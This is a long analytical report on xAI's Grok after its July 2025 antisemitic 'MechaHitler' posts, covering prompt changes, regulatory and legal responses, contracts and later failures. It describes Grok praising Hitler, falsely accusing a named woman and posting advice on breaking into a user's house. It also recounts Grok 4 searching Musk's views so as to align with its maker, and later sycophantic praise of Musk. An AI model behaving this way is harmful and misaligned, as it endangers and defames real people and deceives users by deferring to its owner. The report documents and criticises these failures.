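xAI is the only source for the claims that an update went live at 11 p.m., that it accidentally restored the old instructions, that the model had not changed, and that three particular lines caused the posts. These claims are plausible, but the Hollywood replies show that they do not fully explain Grok's antisemitism that week.

xAI should have the records that would settle most of this. Its code history would show who made the update, when and why, and whether the old instructions dated from the spring. Logs of the full text sent to the model would be even better. The log for the first Steinberg reply would show whether the three lines were there, what Grok had retrieved, and whether the user had hidden any instructions in the request. The log for the "Jewish executives" reply would show whether the lines published on 6 July were already in use.

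To test whether the model itself contributed, an outsider would also need a list of the versions xAI ran behind the bot from late June to 12 July. The company could then run the logged Steinberg request on the June and July versions, with and without the old instructions. If only the instructions made a difference, xAI's explanation of 8 July would be right. If the July version gave vile answers without them and the June version did not, the cause would be training.

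## What did governments and courts do?

xAI need not show its logs to the public, but a court or a regulator can demand them. Turkey and Poland both took formal steps on 9 July 2025, the day after the worst posts. French prosecutors turned to Grok in November over a different post, and in the United States members of Congress wrote to xAI. None of these authorities appears to have published findings about what went wrong in July. Most of the official action against Grok in 2026 has concerned another matter, the sexual images of real people that it made at users' request.

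### Turkey

Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation into replies in which Grok had insulted President Erdoğan and Atatürk. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reported that the replies also insulted the Prophet Muhammad. Turkish law punishes such insults with up to four years in prison, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The prosecutors' statement, as quoted by Bianet, attributed the "offensive statements" to Grok and accused no person. There was no obvious person to charge, since the users had only typed requests and nobody at xAI had approved the answers.

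Prosecutors could get the posts blocked without establishing who was guilty. Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace granted their request on 9 July, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University, said the authorities had identified about 50 posts.

In practice, the order was much narrower than the nationwide ban on Grok that Bianet described, and the chatbot stayed available in Turkey. Turkish Minute's *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account, citing national security* reported that X deleted some of the 50 posts and hid others only from users in Turkey. The transport and infrastructure minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said Turkey had not banned Grok outright but would do so if necessary.

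In September 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account under Article 8/A of Internet Law No. 5651, which covers national security and public order. X had not complied by 12 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye blocks access to Grok's X account over national security concerns*. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* reports that nobody had enforced the order by August 2026. Internet providers also received the order, but they cannot easily block a single account because traffic to X is encrypted. They can see that a customer is visiting the site but not which page. Without X's help, Turkey would have to block all of X.

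The 12 posts in that title are separate from the 50 of July. They repeat allegations about favouritism in public hiring, stock market manipulation, an irregular academic appointment and fake diplomas. Courts blocked at least eight of them after the July episode. Turkish courts have thus used the same kind of order to block both crude abuse and claims of official misconduct. Faruk Çayır, a lawyer, warned that trying to stop AI systems from answering on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship.

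### Poland and the European Union

Polskie Radio reported that Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, said on the radio that he would report Grok to the European Commission and seek a possible fine against X. He wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, on 9 July. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* quotes his request for an investigation into "an alleged breach of the DSA".

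The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. It requires the largest platforms to look for serious risks that their services create, such as the spread of illegal content, and take steps to reduce them. The Commission enforces these duties itself and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Gawkowski's letter raised what Tar (2025), in *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe*, called "systemic risks to fundamental rights". That was a sensible basis for a complaint about abuse of politicians, because calling a prime minister a traitor is not obviously illegal. The Commission can examine whether X managed the risk properly without ruling on every post.

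On 19 September 2025, ten weeks after the posts, the European Commission sent X a formal request for information about Grok, including questions on "the antisemitic content generated by @grok in mid-2025". The quotation comes from a later Commission press release, which the South African news site IT-Online reprinted. The request made the July posts part of an EU proceeding, but a request for information only gathers evidence and does not accuse anyone of an offence.

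The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. The decision came from an older case, not from the Polish complaint, and concerned deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok's deployment on X. According to PAP, Gawkowski said the next day that it had done so at Poland's request. His July 2025 letter may have contributed, but the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) is mainly about sexual images, which had spread widely on X only weeks before. Gawkowski's comments were also about those images.

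Still, the investigation is broad enough to cover the July posts. The Commission mentions sexual images as only one example of illegal content. It is also investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions and sent the assessment to the Commission before deploying them. If X failed to do this when it launched the @grok bot in March 2025, the breach came before both scandals, and the July posts would be evidence of what followed. The Commission does not appear to have made any finding about the July posts so far.

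### France

The French case began before the July posts and was unrelated to them. In January 2025, member of parliament Éric Bothorel and a senior public official reported to prosecutors that someone might be using X's algorithm for foreign interference. The Parquet de Paris (2025), the city's public prosecutor's office, handed the investigation to the gendarmerie on 9 July and announced it two days later.

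Grok became part of the case in November 2025, after posting in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a common claim among Holocaust deniers. Two days later the post was still on X and had a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. AP reported that Grok eventually posted a correction, but X added no explanation. Denying Nazi crimes against humanity has been an offence in France since 1990. The prosecutors said they would also analyse how the AI works, according to European Jewish Congress' *French authorities probing Grok AI over “Holocaust-denying comments”*. No authority appears to have announced a similar technical examination after the July posts.

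On 3 February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices. They invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. The Parquet de Paris (2026) listed suspected offences including Holocaust denial, sexual deepfakes, and complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children. X "categorically" denied wrongdoing and Musk spoke of a "political attack" (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*).

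Musk did not attend. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Euronews (2026), the US Justice Department did not want to help the French and accused them of interfering with an American company that the First Amendment protects.

On 6 May, the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The Parquet de Paris (2026) listed nine groups of offences, the last being denial of crimes against humanity "facilitated" by Grok, a word that leaves open who committed the denial. The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that comes before any decision on a trial. Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section, was still calling for formal investigation in a book due in September, according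 to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026). The judges had apparently not acted on the request by then.

The prosecutors did not mention the posts of 8 July in their statements. Praising Hitler is a different offence from denying his crimes, and the post about Auschwitz came four months after xAI said it had fixed the bot.

### The United States

American officials had less legal power to act, because the First Amendment protects most hateful speech, including praise of Hitler. The members of Congress who wrote to xAI on 21 July asked about its tests, any warning signs and the checks it had promised in May, but the company did not have to answer unless a committee issued a subpoena. It is not clear whether xAI replied.

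Will Stancil said he was considering a private lawsuit. In a post quoted in The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk faces legal threat after Grok AI posts graphic comments*, he wrote, "I want to do discovery on why Grok is suddenly doing this." Discovery is the stage of an American case in which each side must give the other relevant documents, so a lawsuit might have forced xAI to hand over the logs and the code history. Stancil does not appear to have sued.

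His case would not have been simple, because defamation requires a false statement of fact and nobody would read a violent fantasy as a report of something that happened. He might have done better by arguing that xAI had negligently released a bot that told strangers how to break into his house. The woman Grok wrongly named as "Cindy Steinberg" had a more conventional complaint, since the bot had falsely said she celebrated children's deaths.

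Another former insider, AI engineer Devin Kim, sued xAI in California, claiming that it fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok's safety. He says he had repeatedly complained to his supervisors and was about to give a presentation to xAI's leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). This is an employment dispute, and the report does not connect it to the July posts. But Kim left only two months after them, so the case could produce evidence about how xAI tested Grok that summer.

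The many suits over Grok's images are separate from the July 2025 posts, but they raise the same question of who is responsible for what Grok produces. In a class action filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs say xAI failed to prevent thousands of sexual deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Virginia and Oregon also sued SpaceX and X Corp. on 23 November 2026.

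### Are the bot's replies xAI's own words?

A social network is usually not liable for what its users write. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Godard (2026) explains in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* that French and European law similarly protects a host that takes no active part in selecting or approving what it carries. The legal dispute is over whether a public reply from Grok counts as something a user provided.

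The argument for treating Grok's posts as other people's content is that users request them. Grok normally replies in a thread only when someone tags it, and on 8 July many people asked it for the abusive replies they got. Musk shifted some of the blame to them when he said that Grok was too eager to be manipulated. xAI has made a similar argument in court over images. It sued a user named Harwood, who faces criminal charges in South Carolina, and wants him to cover its losses if his alleged victims sue the company, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. Grok's replies also sometimes repeat material that other people wrote, taken from the thread or a search.

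Section 230 does not protect a company that is partly responsible for creating the content. A user asked which historical figure could deal with "this problem", but xAI's model wrote the answer, following xAI's instructions, and xAI's software published it under an official account. On 12 July xAI said that its own instructions had steered the bot, which made it harder to argue that the users were the only authors. That argument is weakest for the first Steinberg reply, since the user supplied a picture and a question and Grok added the remark about the surname.

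X Corp. ran the network and xAI ran the bot, so X could still argue that it was merely the host and that xAI was an account holder like any other. That would be hard to argue when both companies belong to the same group and X builds the bot into its service. The French prosecutors want the judges to place both companies under formal investigation. Godard also mentions unconfirmed press reports that French magistrates may treat X as a co-author of its users' offences, which would go well beyond responsibility for Grok.

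A free-speech defence would be awkward for xAI to combine with Section 230. American law protects companies' speech, but if xAI claimed that Grok's replies were its own protected speech, it could hardly also say that they were information from somebody else, as Section 230 requires. Gawkowski rejected the free-speech defence altogether, saying that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence", according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Poland*, which cites Reuters.

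Courts have ruled on parts of this question in other cases. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with her claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. At that early stage, the judge was not prepared to hold that the bot's output was speech. The same month, a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned its user that it could be wrong.

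The court decision closest to the July incident came from Germany. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court granted a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely stated on X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated the reply as xAI's own statement because the company had published it through the Grok account. That reasoning would apply equally to Grok's replies of 8 July, although a preliminary order from one regional court does not settle the law, even in Germany.

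Even if the words count as xAI's, a plaintiff may have to show that the company was at fault. No employee chose to publish the Steinberg reply. But xAI said it had noticed "undesired responses" that morning, and it left the bot running until the afternoon. A claim over a reply from the last few hours would therefore be stronger than a claim over the first reply.

Some authorities avoid the problem of authorship by looking at how the company designed and tested its product. Virginia and Oregon accuse the companies behind Grok of deliberately choosing weak safeguards to attract users, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), summarising a Wired report. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) notes that Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA also concern the risks of X's services. Under that approach,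 the main issue for the July posts would be whether xAI tested the 7 July update before releasing it. The company has not said whether it did.

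## What did the episode cost xAI?

xAI's known losses were small. In August 2025 the US government left the company out of a round of deals with AI suppliers, probably in part because of the posts, but xAI had its own deal by the end of September. It had also won a defence contract in July, and by mid-2026 the American military was using Grok in its targeting system.

### The federal purchasing deal

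In the summer of 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for US federal agencies, was negotiating with AI companies to supply their chatbots to the whole government for almost nothing. The companies had reason to agree because an agency whose staff got used to a chatbot might later pay for a larger subscription.

xAI was in talks before the posts. A source told the government technology site FedScoop that GSA employees had met xAI representatives on 4 June, without Musk. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* also describes an xAI service agreement with a file marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". On 14 July, xAI announced that it had joined the GSA's schedule, a catalogue from which any agency can order, according to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*.

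In August the GSA made deals with OpenAI and Anthropic but not with xAI. It also launched USAi, a platform where federal employees can try different models, and did not include Grok. Wired reported that the GSA had planned a similar deal with xAI, and that it fell through after the antisemitic posts. Two of Wired's sources said they believed the posts were the reason. By then the reseller Carahsoft had stopped listing xAI among its federal products.

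The GSA did not confirm this. It told FedScoop that a model's absence was not "exclusion or a final determination". Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, had said earlier that month that his team still had to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 before a safety board could consider them. Politics may also have contributed, since Musk had fallen out with President Trump in June and Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies. The posts were probably not the only obstacle, but they are the one that people with knowledge of the talks cited.

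On 25 September 2025 the General Services Administration announced that agencies could use Grok 4 for 42 cents each until March 2027 (GSA, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to charge $1, Google charged 47 cents and Meta charged nothing, according to Fortune (2025). At 42 cents each, 500 agencies would have paid xAI a total of $210, so the income lost to the delay was trivial. The delay did more harm by giving competitors several weeks' head start with government customers.

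The GSA still had doubts about Grok after the deal. In February 2026, GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on USAi, although employees still could not use Grok there, largely because of safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) quotes an internal GSA report that found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Musk had similarly called Grok "too compliant" after the July posts. Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA's commissioner for federal purchasing, said that the agency had followed its procedures and stood by its decision on Grok.

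### The defence contract

xAI's Defense Department contract became public on 14 July 2025, six days after the worst posts and two days after the apology. It was worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received contracts with the same limit. The guaranteed minimum was $2 million, according to NBC News' *Musk's xAI was a late addition*.

Glenn Parham, who had helped the Pentagon plan the programme, told NBC News that work on it began in October 2024 and that nobody had discussed xAI by the time he left in March 2025. The choice "came out of nowhere", he said. If he is right, the Pentagon added xAI between March and July, probably before Grok praised Hitler. It could still have postponed or withdrawn the award after the posts.

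The Defense Department decided not to exclude xAI. It told NBC News that several advanced models had produced "questionable outputs" during development and that these risks did not justify excluding the company. The department's contracts with AI companies were for prototypes, and each company had to obtain authorisation before its model could run on a government network. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought the military would benefit from working with as many AI companies as possible.

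Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the Pentagon's contract with xAI "wrong" and "dangerous". Other Democrats also cited the posts in letters, including those described in Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025) and the Office of Senator Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). The Pentagon kept the contract.

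Some officials had distrusted Grok long before July. The Wall Street Journal reports that under President Biden the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue any use of it. Its concerns included weak guardrails and too little red-teaming by xAI. In November 2024, several months before the @grok bot existed, a classified National Security Agency review found security problems with Grok that it did not find with other models, such as Anthropic's Claude. Later caution about Grok inside the government may therefore stem as much from those earlier findings as from the MechaHitler posts.

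### Military use in 2026

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic gave xAI its biggest opening. Until February 2026, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and signed an agreement for classified use, a defence official confirmed to Axios (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026).

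Quality does not seem to have been the deciding factor. Gregory Allen, who had worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told The Wall Street Journal that he did not consider Grok and Claude "peers in performance". Around the same time, Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, resigned. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought. His team had circulated memos about Grok's safety problems. More than 30 organisations signed a letter urging the government to bar federal use of Grok, the third such appeal, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. A congressional letter published that month by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) again raised the antisemitic posts.

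In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said under oath that the military was using Grok in Project Maven, its AI-assisted targeting programme. Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had enabled American forces to use over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He also praised "the greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model".

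This is limited evidence of Grok's importance. Stanley's figures describe Maven as a whole, and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* points out that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own. xAI had signed its agreement for classified use only in late February, and in March the government acknowledged that Claude was still in use for the war. The government also had a motive to stress Grok's importance. It was defending xAI against a lawsuit over gas turbines at one of the company's data centres, and it argued that the military needed what the turbines powered.

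The Pentagon gave ordinary staff access to Grok on 31 August 2026 by adding it to GenAI.mil, a platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the department had cleared it for sensitive but unclassified data. In February, Axios had described Grok as available on unclassified military systems, presumably ones other than GenAI.mil, since a Pentagon spokesman was still promising that month to add it there.

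Google's Gemini had joined the platform in December 2025, more than eight months before Grok. But ChatGPT arrived on the same day as Grok, and OpenAI had had no comparable scandal. In July 2025, Parham had given a more mundane reason to expect a delay, predicting that xAI would need much longer than its competitors because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been through an approval process lasting over a year.

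### The launches of July 2025

The scandal did not interrupt xAI's commercial plans. The company launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the worst posts, and had good results to advertise, including a high score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by subject experts. But according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI*, weeks of scandal had "overshadowed the company's technological advances".

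Tesla began adding Grok to its cars on 12 July, the day of the apology. Musk ran both companies, so Tesla's decision is weak evidence of whether an independent carmaker would have accepted Grok that week.

Investors do not seem to have been deterred for long either. SpaceX, which owned xAI by then, went public on 12 June 2026 in the largest IPO in history. But the buyers were also investing in a rocket business, so the sale is not a good measure of what they thought of Grok.

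### Linda Yaccarino's resignation

Linda Yaccarino announced on 9 July, the day after Grok praised Hitler, that she was stepping down as chief executive of X. In her announcement, she gave no reason for leaving and did not mention the posts, though many readers connected the two events. She thanked Musk and wrote that "the best is yet to come". He replied, "Thank you for your contributions."

Several reports put Linda Yaccarino's decision to step down as CEO of X before 8 July. *The New York Times* reported, according to TheFly, that she had discussed her plans with employees earlier that week, before the antisemitic posts. NBC News' *Linda Yaccarino to step down as CEO of Elon Musk-owned X* cites a source who said her departure had been in the works for over a week, which would mean the planning began before the Hollywood replies of 5 and 6 July.

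Yaccarino had other reasons to leave. *Yaccarino's Break From Musk Was Months in the Making* (Vranica, Saeedy and Toonkel, 2025) describes X's merger with xAI as effectively a demotion for her. She had clashed with X's finance chief over spending, and xAI's executives presented the company's plans to investors without her. She told people close to her that it was a good time to leave because some advertisers had returned and X now brought in a smaller share of the merged company's revenue.

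The posts may still have affected when Yaccarino announced her departure, but nobody has produced evidence of that. *Linda Yaccarino is leaving Elon Musk's X after two years as CEO* (Duffy) notes that it is not clear she had any control over Grok. An X employee told Duffy that Yaccarino's exit was not entirely surprising, given how hard it had been to persuade advertisers to return. The employee traced that problem to 2023, when Musk publicly swore at companies that had stopped advertising. X's monthly audience had also fallen by about a quarter during her two years there, from 915.9 million to 684.2 million, before the July posts could have had any effect.

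### Jewish organisations

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, called the posts "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", according to PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025). The Combat Antisemitism Movement was more concerned about Grok's training data, which experts it cited saw as the deeper problem. It pointed out that xAI trains Grok on posts from X, where it said extremist content was spreading, and argued that social media algorithms built to hold people's attention often reward antisemitic posts. If so, deleting a few old instructions would leave much of the problem in place. The organisation did not show which posts xAI had used for training or what effect they had, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

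### Researchers at rival companies

Safety researchers at competing companies mostly criticised xAI's working methods. Nolan quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called xAI's failure to publish a safety report for Grok 4 "reckless" and a break from "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". Such a report normally describes the dangerous abilities a company tested for, the results and the safeguards it added in response. Marks wrote that "one wonders what evals they ran" and whether xAI had done them properly. He also complained that Grok 4 showed worrying behaviour that xAI had not documented.

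Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he had been reluctant to comment on a competitor but that "it's not about competition", according to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Both men worked for companies competing with xAI for customers, including the Pentagon. But anyone could check their main complaint, that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and frequent critic of the AI industry who worked for neither company, raised the same omission with NBC News and called Grok "probably the least safe of these systems".

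xAI did publish a safety document for Grok 4, which it called a model card, in August 2025. By then the model had been in use for several weeks. The document came too late for anyone deciding whether to use Grok 4 at launch, and it could not explain the July posts, which came from the bot's earlier model.

### Correcting mistakes in public

xAI's main defence was that its openness to the public helped it to correct mistakes, as it had suggested in its notice of 8 July and as Igor Babuschkin had argued in February. Katie Miller, who worked for xAI and was married to a senior Trump aide, went further on the day of the defence contract and called Grok the "only truth-seeking AI available to the US Government", Mathews reported.

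The argument about users has some merit. They try far more requests than a company's testers can, and they posted the July failures publicly. A private chatbot could give similar answers for weeks before anyone outside the conversation noticed.

But the bot kept running for hours after xAI noticed the bad replies, and people had already read posts such as the advice on breaking into Will Stancil's house by the time xAI deleted them. Red-teaming can find some of the same faults before release, without exposing a real person to them.

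Public correction also depends on a fault being obvious and on many people seeing it. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, gave NBC News the example of a model that writes a daily report for a commander and includes something false. Millions of X users could recognise praise of Hitler at once, but only a few people would see the commander's report, and they might be unable to tell that part of it was false.

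## Did the repairs hold?

The @grok bot does not appear to have returned to praising Hitler after xAI switched it back on in July 2025. But the model xAI released on 9 July was soon giving its surname as "Hitler", though the cause was different. Since then Grok has posted Holocaust denial, racist abuse and a call for Musk's assassination. Some of these failures had causes that the July repairs did not address.

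### Grok 4's surname

When users asked Grok 4 for its surname and typed nothing else, it consistently replied "Hitler", according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. In a statement of 15 July, which Willison (2025) quoted, xAI explained that Grok has no surname, so the model searched the internet for one and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The software added the search results to the model's input, where the only thing resembling a surname was "Hitler".

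Grok gave this answer without being provoked and without a hostile thread whose tone it could match. The answer did not endorse Hitler. xAI had removed the deprecated instructions (D), but the posts of 8 July had become part of the search results (R). Deleting those posts could not solve the problem because news reports and jokes about them were all over the web.

xAI dealt with it by adding lines to the prompt. For questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, the new text warned that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". Grok was to "represent the identity you already know" and avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked", probably because users could still get Grok to search by telling it to.

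The repair suited the problem, but it covered only false material about Grok and did not protect anyone else who was the subject of a viral joke.

### Searching for Musk's opinion

Users also noticed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the model's displayed reasoning included a search of Musk's posts for the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas. Others saw similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called this "far more insidious" than the antisemitic posts.

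xAI's statement also covers this behaviour. Asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. It knew that it was Grok 4 and that xAI had built it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject, in order to align itself with the company.

The wording of the question made a large difference. The Decoder reports that when a user asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, Grok drew on a range of sources and made tables of arguments for and against. Grok also did not consult Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

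Grok 4's prompt contained no instruction to follow Musk, and it called for sources representing all sides on contested subjects. The habit of following him therefore came from the model's own reasoning about who had made it, so xAI could not stop it by deleting an instruction. By 13 July xAI had added a comment to the prompt file stating that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". A day earlier, xAI had told the public that the MechaHitler posts had nothing to do with the model. The two statements concern different models and different faults, but the comment shows that xAI did not attribute every problem with Grok to its instructions.

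On 15 July xAI added a line requiring Grok's answers to come from its "independent analysis" and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". This could stop the searches, but Grok would still not be independent of xAI, because the company's training shapes any opinion it gives without searching. xAI does not appear to have announced that it finished the promised repair to the model.

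### The return of the "politically incorrect" line

xAI soon restored the line it had removed on the evening of 8 July. By 11 July, The Decoder had found that Grok 4's prompt allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported. The revised prompt for the @grok bot also restored the permission, but now required "empirical evidence" for such claims.

In principle, the extra words stop Grok from relying on a think tank's opinion alone. They probably did little to reduce the risk of another MechaHitler episode, because the worst posts began well after xAI published the earlier wording. When xAI later restored the permission, Grok did not go back to praising Hitler, which gives some support to xAI's decision to blame other lines. This evidence is not conclusive, because xAI had also moved the bot from Grok 3 to Grok 4, and the newer model may have been less sensitive to the same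 words.

### Are the published prompts still useful?

Publication worked well in mid-July. xAI posted its changes on GitHub, and Willison could link to the exact lines on the day of the statement. The Future of Life Institute still gave the company a D in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) on 17 July, with a score of 1.23 on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI ranked fourth of seven companies in the index, which also covers areas such as risk assessment and governance.

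In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's repository contained prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the @grok bot and the button that explains posts. It also contained the text that xAI puts before requests from programmers who use its models. Anthropic was still the only other company assessed that published its prompts, but, as Willison had reported, it left out the descriptions of the tools its model could use.

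The institute wrote that xAI regularly released "the full text of the system prompt" used across its products. That was too generous, given the gap Willison had found in July. An assessor can confirm that a file exists and that xAI has updated it, but only xAI can confirm that the live service uses it.

A dispute over Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version, shows how hard this is to check from outside. In July 2025 an anonymous subscriber reported that it refused to show its system prompt. Babuschkin had earlier written, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," in a post that he or xAI later deleted. Willison first thought the restriction was deliberate. He then added that it might be a display fault, and that some of the text users had extracted might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy had found by searching. He concluded that it was impossible to tell for sure.

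The updates then stopped. In September 2026 the GitHub page still showed 18 November 2025 as the date of the last change. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a directory of software projects, still describes the files as offering transparency into Grok's behaviour, but they may be out of date. xAI had changed its published prompts at least four times between 6 and 15 July 2025. It probably needed more changes in the ten months after the last update, when it announced new limits on Grok and its engineers investigated more offensive replies. Either xAI made its repairs in places the files do not cover, or the files no longer match what it runs. Either way, the public can't use them to find the cause of a new failure.

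xAI's grades also fell. It was still fourth in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), where it had a C for sharing information. In July 2026 it had a D for this and an F overall, with a score of 0.65, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI was now seventh, of nine companies. The institute changed the number of indicators between editions, so the scores are not exactly comparable. It also gave xAI an F for current harms, a grade that only Mistral shared.

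Published prompts alone would not explain Grok's behaviour, because they don't show how it was trained. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave xAI no points in 2025 for basic information about its models, and gave none to Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral or OpenAI either.

### How does Grok handle antisemitism in tests?

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) began the largest test within a month of the apology. Between August and October 2025, it held more than 25,000 chats with six models, as described in *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). Its researchers asked survey and open-ended questions, held longer conversations, and had the models summarise documents and interpret images. Human and AI evaluators assessed how well each model recognised and countered classic antisemitic tropes, hostility to Zionism or Zionists,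 and extremist narratives from across the political spectrum.

Grok came last in the ADL's index of how well AI models counter antisemitism, with 21 points out of 100. Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* gives the other scores as 80 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini and 31 for Meta's Llama.

The ADL tested whether models object to hateful material, so a model that neutrally summarised an antisemitic document would score badly even if it added nothing of its own. A low score therefore does not mean that Grok was still praising Hitler. On average, the models did worst on summaries. Most did better on classic tropes, such as Jewish control of the media, than on anti-Zionist or extremist material. The overall score also depends on the ADL's decision to treat much hostility to Zionism as antisemitism, which many people dispute. All six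 models faced the same test, so none of this explains why Grok did so much worse than the others.

The index cannot show whether the July repairs made Grok better or worse, because the ADL had not run it before. The ADL also imitated ordinary users and left out "bad actors", whereas many of the people writing to Grok on 8 July were trying to get it to say something vile. The 2026 audit found that Grok could by then answer a plain question about Nazism correctly, even from a user sympathetic to the Nazis. But the ADL's results suggest that in 2025 it was bad at recognising similar ideas inside a document or a longer task.

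The ADL ran a smaller test in March 2026, during the war with Iran. It put eight questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian and collected 800 answers. All four were worse at rejecting antisemitic claims in Persian, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*. Grok stood out for citing a Star Trek fan account on X and another account that appeared to impersonate the Ayatollah. The rule against trusting X applied only to questions about Grok itself, and eight months after the surname episode Grok was still treating posts by unreliable strangers as evidence.

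### Later failures

#### Praise of Musk

In posts in November 2025, Grok called Musk "the single greatest person in modern history" and claimed that he was fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. Musk wrote on 20 November that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting", which means requests designed to trick a model. He had given a similar explanation for the Hitler posts in July. However, The Daily Beast found that many of the requests were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without being asked to.

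A new model is a more likely cause. Grok 4.1 was announced only two days before Musk's post, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk*. The page also lists a news report that the model was more sycophantic than its predecessor. Sycophancy normally means flattering the user, so that would not by itself explain why Grok flattered xAI's owner. Grok 4's tendency to defer to Musk is a closer parallel. The instruction xAI added in July barred Grok from adopting Musk's stated beliefs but did not cover judgements about Musk himself.

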